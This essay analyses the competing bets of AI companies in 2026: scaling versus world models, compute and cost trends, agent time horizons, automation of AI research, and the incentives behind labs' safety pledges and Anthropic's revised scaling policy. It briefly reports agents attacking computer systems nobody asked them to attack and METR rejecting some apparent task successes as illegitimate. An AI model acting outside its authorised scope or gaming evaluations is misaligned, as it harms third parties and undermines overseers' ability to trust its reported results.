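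Google is also studying orbital data centres, and in November 2025 its researchers projected launch prices below $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. That makes Musk's date look much too early, though the idea is reasonable. Meanwhile, SpaceX rents data-centre capacity on the ground to Anthropic. Its orbital plan is also a bet on scaling, since it pays off best if demand for compute outgrows the electricity available on Earth.

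### What each bet requires

| Bet | What has to be true | It can pay off even if |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | All five claims, until the contracts have paid for themselves | A new method appears that they can copy in time |
| Hyperscalers | Customers pay for enough compute, and suppliers deliver power and chips | Larger training runs stop improving models |
| AMI Labs and World Labs | World models do physical or spatial tasks better or more cheaply than language models | Language models take over most office work |
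| Ineffable Intelligence | Agents can learn more from experience than from human data, with rewards that work outside games | The method needs enormous amounts of compute |
| Safe Superintelligence | A new idea is worth more than the next big increase in compute | Scaling still works |
| DeepSeek | A cheaper model can come close enough to the best one | The best models keep improving |
| SpaceX in orbit | Demand for compute outgrows power on the ground, and launches become much cheaper | Any of the training methods wins |

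Few of these bets exclude each other. AMI could dominate factory robots while Anthropic sells software agents to banks. Frontier labs also use the methods that supposedly compete with their own. They used reinforcement learning to turn ordinary language models into *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Google DeepMind built the Genie world models that Emulate's founders worked on. Silver differs from the labs in how far he would go without human data.

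The sharpest conflict is between frontier labs and the companies that follow them with cheaper models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so any cloud company can run them and charge little more than the cost of the compute. If most customers are satisfied with such a model, a frontier lab can't recover what it spent on a better one. The hyperscaler would still earn money renting computing power to whoever ran the cheaper model, though it could lose the lab as a customer.

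None of the start-ups has shown a method that needs very little compute. Such a method would hurt both labs and hyperscalers, but Sutskever, for one, expects to need big computers.

### Investors on both sides

The investor lists overlap heavily.

| Investor | Backs or builds today's large models | Backs or builds rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic | AMI Labs, World Labs, Safe Superintelligence, Odyssey |
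| Alphabet | Gemini, Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence, its own world models |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Odyssey |
| Sequoia Capital | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable Intelligence |

Nvidia has the simplest motive for investing, because all these companies need chips and will spend some of Nvidia's investment on them. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) lists the investment arms of both Nvidia and its competitor AMD among Odyssey's backers. The people involved also overlap. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that LeCun and Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, have both joined 224 Ventures, a fund with just over $100 million.

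Odyssey's entire funding round equals 0.14 percent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. An Amazon executive who was almost sure Odyssey would fail could still approve the investment, as insurance or as a way to win a cloud customer.

AMI's new investors paid $1.03 billion for about 23 percent of the company. If later funding rounds halve their share, success takes ten years and failure leaves them with nothing, an expected return of 15 percent a year requires a 3.7 percent chance that AMI becomes worth $1 trillion, or a 37 percent chance that it becomes worth $100 billion. So they think LeCun has either a decent chance of building a large company or a small chance of building one of the largest in the world.

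Data-centre builders can't accept such long odds, because a data centre will never be worth a hundred times what it cost. A hyperscaler's $200 billion therefore implies a higher probability of success than AMI's $1 billion does, but far less than 200 times as high.

### Better algorithms, and the compute needed to find them

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the researchers who measured the scaling laws, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress, which means getting more out of the same compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

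That count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to the post suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

A training run of 10^26 operations is cheap by the industry's standards. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, about 70 times as much. The rest must have gone mainly on serving customers, running experiments and training other models. So Anthropic's spending is much less of a bet on ever larger training runs than its size suggests.

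Kaplan's account might seem to favour a small company with good ideas, and to sit badly with Amodei's view that cleverness matters little. But the two are easier to reconcile if finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute. Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

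software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI tools quadruple a lab's effective research labour while its compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If research compute quadruples as well, progress is four times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the reasoning is sound because researchers with no compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

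Some ideas also work well only at scale. In an example with invented numbers, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a mixture of experts that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A start-up that tested the idea on the small run might well discard it. Crediting the improvement to the algorithm alone or to the compute alone would be misleading.

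Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a new method improving models inside the big labs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's post, that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical loss after *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Across the industry, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

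These figures support Sutskever's view that pretraining on more text was no longer enough. But the scaling labs found and used this method themselves, which counts against his expectation that the answer would come from outside those labs.

Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of *perplexity*, a standard measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This makes it hard to argue that pretraining has stalled. But the curve doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from extra compute and how much from better algorithms or data, and Radar Digital notes that progress on measures of capability has not sped up as much.

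### Falling costs

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in an Epoch AI article, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of compute has fallen much more slowly, so cheaper chips explain only part of the drop. Better models and software, and perhaps thinner profit margins, must explain the rest.

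Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on a different one. All of them measure the cost of answering test questions, which leaves out the retries and human checking that real work needs.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new AI ability falls fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter. At that rate, an answer that costs a dollar when only the best model can give it costs 34 cents three months later and just over one cent after a year. A lab that spends heavily to reach a new level therefore has a few months to charge a high price for it. After that, it needs a better model or far more customers at the low price.

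Cheaper methods overtake expensive ones every few months, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that none will. OpenAI undercut its own model in the o3 example, which suggests that a lab can survive falling prices if it keeps releasing cheaper models. Anthropic's revenue also grew several times over while prices fell. For hyperscalers, the effect depends on demand. If the compute needed for each task falls 13-fold, customers have to run 13 times as many tasks, or harder ones, to keep the same data centres busy. So far they have, as the chip shortage in 2026 shows.

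### Abilities beyond text

In 2026 AI solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which many sceptics of language models had not expected. Between March and November, scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Both results are strong evidence against the view that these systems only recombine what they have read. They don't show whether more computing power or better algorithms produced the gains, or whether the abilities are worth their cost.

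Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Results on ordinary office work are more mixed. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

None of this evidence is directly about controlling robots, where LeCun and Li make their strongest case. A robot must handle slippery objects and blocked cameras, and it can't practise a million times in a real kitchen without breaking things. Believers in scaling don't necessarily expect quick progress here either. *AI in 2030* argues for compute but says the physical parts of scientific research will probably advance less than the digital parts by 2030. Slow progress in robotics over the next few years would therefore fit both sides' forecasts. LeCun would find it much harder to explain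 a robot that learned new household tasks from a language model's general training, with little practice of its own.

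## Disagreement over agents: what AI will be used for and who will pay

Most of the companies expect agents to bring in much of the money to pay for all this computing power. They disagree about how soon an agent can work reliably for days at a time and which jobs it will do first. They also disagree about who will keep the profit: the company that makes the model, the owner of the data centre, the seller of an application built on the model, or the customer. A lab could be right that agents will soon do a week's work unaided and still go bankrupt if competition pushes the price down to the cost of running them.

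### The companies' plans

Anthropic sells coding and office agents to businesses. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a summary of the prospectus, puts usage-based billing at 83 percent of 2025 revenue and counts more than 11,900 customers above $100,000. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* says Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". So Anthropic needs agents to do work that companies value highly, and needs its own to stay better than the alternatives.

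OpenAI combines subscriptions, advertising and business agents. It announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT on its free and cheapest paid plans. This plan depends less on having the best model, as long as people keep using ChatGPT out of habit and advertisers will pay to reach them. But a flat subscription suits conversation better than it suits agents. OpenAI's heaviest users among its own researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing on coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. No ordinary monthly fee would cover that. (If the computing really costs OpenAI that much, its managers must think a day of those agents' work is worth at least $23,000, which is a fairly clear revealed forecast.)

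Meta hopes to profit from assistants for its billions of users. It told investors in October that Muse, its AI for consumers, is "very compute-intensive to run", as Fitzgerald quotes it. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once revenue has grown. The tenfold forecast is plausible, since the price of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. But if Meta has to keep making Muse smarter to keep its users, it will use up much of the saving. The plan also depends on people using the assistant in ways that bring in money.

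Microsoft and Amazon sell computing capacity and tools for building agents on several companies' models. Both need agents to be popular, whichever lab makes the best ones. Amazon, a part-owner of Anthropic, expanded access to OpenAI's models on its Bedrock service in April, Axios reports. Microsoft has offered Claude alongside OpenAI's models in its Copilot office assistant since 2025. Amazon said in October that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking, and that it expected this link to strengthen. If so, Amazon can profit from agents even if the models become very cheap.

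### How long agents can work

The best-known measurements of agents' progress come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model itself may finish much sooner. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, times people on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

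P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158. In October, METR's page listed some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without a horizon. If the trend continued, the best models of December 2026 would have a horizon of about 60 hours, or a week and a half of human work.

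That number is much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 60 hours could be as low as 26 or as high as 140. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

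In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models did badly on work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

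A 50 percent success rate is too low for leaving an agent alone. OpenAI found in November that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen. Agents reach 80 percent success only on much shorter tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR's trend implies the best models in September would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

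Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading. But the 26.7 hours is his extrapolation from a general capabilities index, not a METR measurement. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and everything needed to solve it, while a task inside a company often depends on things nobody wrote down. So the forecast that agents will soon do days of self-contained, checkable work looks well founded, but the forecast that companies will soon leave them unsupervised for days looks much weaker.

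### Which work comes first

An unreliable agent can still be useful if its work is easy to check. Suppose a task takes an employee three hours at $100 an hour. An agent can attempt it for $20 and succeeds 46 percent of the time, and the employee does the task herself if it fails. If she needs half an hour to check the result, the average cost is $20 + $50 + 0.54 × $300 = $232, a saving of $68. If she needs an hour and a half, the average cost is $332, which is $32 more than without the agent.

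This is one reason coding came first. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code in minutes, and the same tests provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Results vary widely even within software. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models.

Office work is somewhere in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they expect of people. The two best models averaged 65 percent in October. But a report that is 65 percent right is worth less than 65 percent of the price of a correct one, because someone has to find and fix the errors.

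The most valuable uses of AI may be narrow. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.2. If they are right, the makers of the best models should earn most of their money from a few kinds of expensive expert work. That would suit Anthropic better than a company selling one assistant to every office worker.

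### Who keeps the value

Two labs can agree about what an agent will do but disagree about whether it will make money. Suppose the leading lab's agent is worth $100 to customers after the cost of running it, and competing labs sell their agents at running cost. The most the leader can charge above running cost is the difference in value between its agent and the next best. If rivals are a year behind, their agent might be worth only $40, so the leader can keep 60 percent of the value. If they are a month behind, their agent might be worth $90, which leaves the leader 10 percent.

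| | Rivals a year behind | Rivals a month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the leader's agent to customers | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the next best agent | 40 | 90 |
| Most the leader can earn above running costs | 60 | 10 |
| Cost of developing the agent | 30 | 30 |
| Leader's profit | 30 | −20 |

A lab will develop the agent if it expects the longer lead but not if it expects the shorter one. A lab that isn't sure needs at least a 40 percent chance of the longer lead to break even. With only a month's lead, the agent would have to be three times as valuable for the lab to cover its costs.

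The cloud owner receives its share of the running costs in both cases, while customers get 40 in one and 90 in the other. A company that sells an application, such as a tool for lawyers, can keep some of the customers' gain if it can switch models and its users can't easily switch applications.

Most evidence from 2026 suggests that leads last for months. The price of new abilities has been falling by about two thirds within a quarter. Anthropic's revenue also seems to respond quickly to competition. Based on the prospectus figures, it rose 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $11.6 billion, but only 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', although he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

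But Anthropic's customers have mostly stayed and bought much more. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's plan, though in such a fast-growing market it doesn't show how much customers would pay for a small advantage.

The size of a lead also depends on the task. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, a lower price than its predecessor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks it is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is the model to use for difficult, complex or long tasks. A lab might therefore keep 60 percent of the value on chip design and almost none on routine emails.

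For now, suppliers of computing power receive far more of Anthropic's revenue than Anthropic keeps as profit. Computing and infrastructure cost it 48 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 and more in the third quarter, while its operating profit in the second quarter was 8 percent of revenue. Some of that computing trained future models, so the spending is partly an investment. But it still helps explain why Amazon and Microsoft are comfortable selling everyone's agents.

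Revenue from businesses has also grown faster than revenue from consumers. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts businesses at about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026) puts them at about 80 percent, with more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. By that spring it had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses. OpenAI, whose revenue comes mainly from consumers, had missed its own targets for revenue and users, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cites. This favours Anthropic's choice of customer, but advertising in ChatGPT was only a few months old by then, so it is too early to call OpenAI's plan a failure.

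### The plan to automate AI research

Anthropic hopes to stay ahead by having AI do AI research. In its October prospectus, it calls this "closing the loop," meaning that Claude helps build a better Claude, which does more of the work on the next one. Mowshowitz considers this the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Companies write warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is better evidence of Anthropic's goal than of how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

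Automated research carries serious risks as well as commercial promise, and the prospectus also says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause.

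Anthropic reports that Claude does a growing share of its coding and research. According to the training company SmarterX, Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By September Claude's share was over 90 percent, and output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

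Progress has sped up far less than code output. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

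METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that allows a cleaner comparison. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 for eight hours, all trying to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task whose results are easy to measure, so it probably provides little evidence about choosing what to research.

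Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main question is whether it will compound. In the model of software progress described earlier, a lab with a fixed supply of computing power needs about 3.5 times as much effective research labour each time it doubles its speed. The lab must also automate the judgement that agents still lack. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded in June that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

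OpenAI is pursuing the same goal. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic may therefore gain little time over OpenAI. But faster progress would make any given lead worth more. If research runs at twice the old speed, a rival one month behind lacks what used to be two months of progress, and the leader can charge for the difference.

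### Fast progress and slow profits

Anthropic's revenue suggests that AI is already very useful to businesses, but most companies don't report any effect on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in August, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

Part of the explanation is that tests of ability favour AI. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. As the checking example showed, a company may save nothing from an agent that succeeds half the time. The company may also have to reorganise its work before it saves anything.

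The survey and the revenue figures also measure different things. McKinsey's percentage counts a company that tried a chatbot the same as one that spends millions on agents. Anthropic's revenue can multiply while the percentage stays flat, because its existing customers are buying much more.

Even a company that benefits greatly from agents may not make more profit. Suppose agents cut a law firm's cost of drafting a contract from $1,000 to $600. If every law firm uses them, competition will push fees down by about $400, and the savings will go to clients. A survey of law firms would then find no effect on profit, even though agents made contracts much cheaper.

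Rapid gains in ability favour Anthropic's plan to sell agents for difficult work and make the plan to automate research more credible. Slow gains in customers' profits are a bigger problem for Microsoft's Copilot, which is sold largely by the employee, because a customer has to believe that most of its staff will benefit. Meta is less exposed, since a person can enjoy an assistant without making a profit from it. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses earn money whenever customers run agents, but they have built capacity for far more use than a few enthusiastic companies can provide. Anthropic would lose revenue soonest if its biggest customers stopped seeing a benefit, because many of them can cut their spending immediately.

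## Disagreement over safety: what companies give up for it

A company that misjudges the demand for agents loses its own money or its investors', but if it misjudges how dangerous its models are, most of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything from it. A company can therefore keep building models even if it expects a serious risk of disaster.

Suppose a lab will gain 300 if its next model works well and lose 100, its whole value, if the model causes a catastrophe. On money alone, it should build the model if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 75 percent. If the public would gain 1,000 from the model but lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the public should want it built only if the chance is below about 9 percent. Managers who think the chance is 30 percent would go ahead, and an outsider who saw them build would learn only that their estimate is below 75 percent. Anthropic's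 prospectus warns of damage that insurance would not cover. Once the company's own money ran out, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

The managers might also be among the victims, so they risk more than their shares. But they would face the same danger if a rival built the model, which is why so much of the argument over safety is about rivals.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still inform a listener, but only if the speaker and the listener want similar things. In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose that number measures the danger from AI. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while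 a lab that knows the number wants rules 0.1 stricter, perhaps because stricter rules would burden its rivals more than itself.

The regulator knows about this bias, so the lab can credibly tell it only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the lab reports "below", the regulator sets the rules at 0.15, the average of that range. If the lab reports "above", the regulator sets them at 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the lab wants the rules set at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. The lab would be tempted to exaggerate in a more precise report. If it wants rules at least 0.25 stricter than the regulator does, it can convey nothing, even when its warning is true.

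David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Anthropic rejects the charge, but anyone who partly believes it has reason to discount the company's warnings, even if they are sincere.

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how giving something up can convey what talk can't. Employers can't see which applicants are able. If a degree raises pay by 30, and the effort it takes is equivalent to losing 20 in pay for an able student but 50 for a less able one, only able students will get it. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing.

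Likewise, a safety measure is evidence that a lab believes there is danger only if a lab that saw none would lose by taking it. Suppose a delay costs a lab $10 million in sales but gains it $4 million through good publicity and a more reliable product. Only a lab that values the reduction in danger at $6 million or more should delay. If the publicity and reliability are worth $12 million, a lab that sees no danger will delay too.

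The table ranks six kinds of evidence by what they usually cost, although a large research budget can cost more than a short delay.

| Evidence | What the company gives up | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Almost nothing | Recruits, publicity, influence on laws |
| Published safety policy | Some freedom, until it revises the policy | Some laws require one |
| Safety research | Money, chips and staff | Better products |
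| Delayed release | Revenue and part of its lead | An unfinished product or a shortage of chips |
| Lost contract | Revenue and the customer's goodwill | Reputation with staff and other customers |
| Refusal to train | Its place at the frontier | Lack of money or ideas |

Spending on safety research does not clearly show what a company gives up for safety, because the same research can improve its products. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on safety has been closely tied to general progress in AI. His example is learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also made early AI assistants possible. A lab that cared only about sales would have paid for that research too.

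### "If we stop, less careful rivals will lead"

A lab that takes the danger seriously and keeps building needs a reason. The usual one has five premises:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not this one does.
2. A company that stops loses its influence over how the others build it.
3. This company is more careful than those that would take its place.
4. Its presence does not speed up the others enough to cancel the benefit.
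5. The companies can't agree in time to slow down together.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

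The argument can justify building at almost any level of danger. Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to reach some dangerous level of AI first. The careful lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if it wins and 20 percent if its rival does. The average risk is 15 percent if it stays in the race and 20 percent if it leaves, so it stays. It would also stay if every risk were ten times smaller (1.5 percent against 2 percent) or four times larger (60 percent against 80 percent). Its decision to keep building shows only that it thinks leaving would make things worse.

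The third premise is easy for a company to believe about itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He concedes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. If both labs in the example carried a 15 percent risk, the careful one would gain nothing by staying.

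Amodei's main reply is that a careful company also changes its rivals. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, as Anthropic (2026) points out in announcing version 3.0 of that policy. But Amodei also says that a company's example has some influence even if it isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for being at the frontier.

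On the fourth premise, he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the example, the careful lab should leave if its presence speeds up both labs enough to add more than five percentage points to the risk from each. Nobody has measured this effect for Anthropic, so the premise rests on judgement. Amodei thinks the company's record supports its strategy overall.

The fifth premise depends on what kind of problem the labs face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if it knows the other will slow down. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If its rivals feel the same way, the labs face what game theorists call an *assurance problem*,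 in which all of them would be content to slow down together and each races only because it can't be sure the others will slow down.

An assurance problem is easier to solve because the labs need proof rather than to change their minds, but that proof would be hard to get. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that continued in secret could take the lead. Amodei adds that companies would find some kinds of coordination legally difficult without government help.

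### Anthropic's promises and their conditions

Under Anthropic's first safety policy, the company's commitments depended on what its models could do. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stronger safeguards in place. Nolan, citing Time magazine, describes the central commitment as a promise never to train a system unless Anthropic could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued.

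In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the American government had become less interested in regulating AI, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

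An appendix lists two conditions under which Anthropic would still delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. One is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a careless competitor is close behind, as in the argument from rivals, neither condition is met and the policy leaves Anthropic free to continue.

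GovAI, an AI policy research group, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, since Anthropic abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Having dropped that promise, Anthropic will find it harder to convince outsiders that it will keep the ones in its current policy.

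Anthropic's June call for a slowdown was cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense, because the condition it set was unlikely to be met soon. Nolan points out that the call came a week after Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially to go public. Some observers wondered whether the company was trying to raise interest in its shares. That is possible, but frightening investors about its own product could also have put them off.

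In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among them. A copy of the signatures saved by akrolsmir (2026) on 28 July has 1,134 names or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some of them probably thought that signing could harm them. The companies themselves gave up very little, since the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter, according to Fist and Khan.

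The October prospectus is more cautious than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic commits to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals do. The other measures for pacing frontier AI development would have to apply across the industry. Investors can sue a company for misleading them, so the prospectus is probably a better guide than the essays to what Anthropic was then prepared to do alone.

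### What Anthropic has paid

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government then put the company on a national security blacklist, according to *What's Happening Now*, although the dispute seemed to be easing by June. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The blacklist threatened more revenue than that because it could also drive away companies that work for the military.

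This was a real cost, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way. But Amodei's objections were about specific dangers. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy. Someone could hold both views and still think the risk of losing control of AI was negligible.

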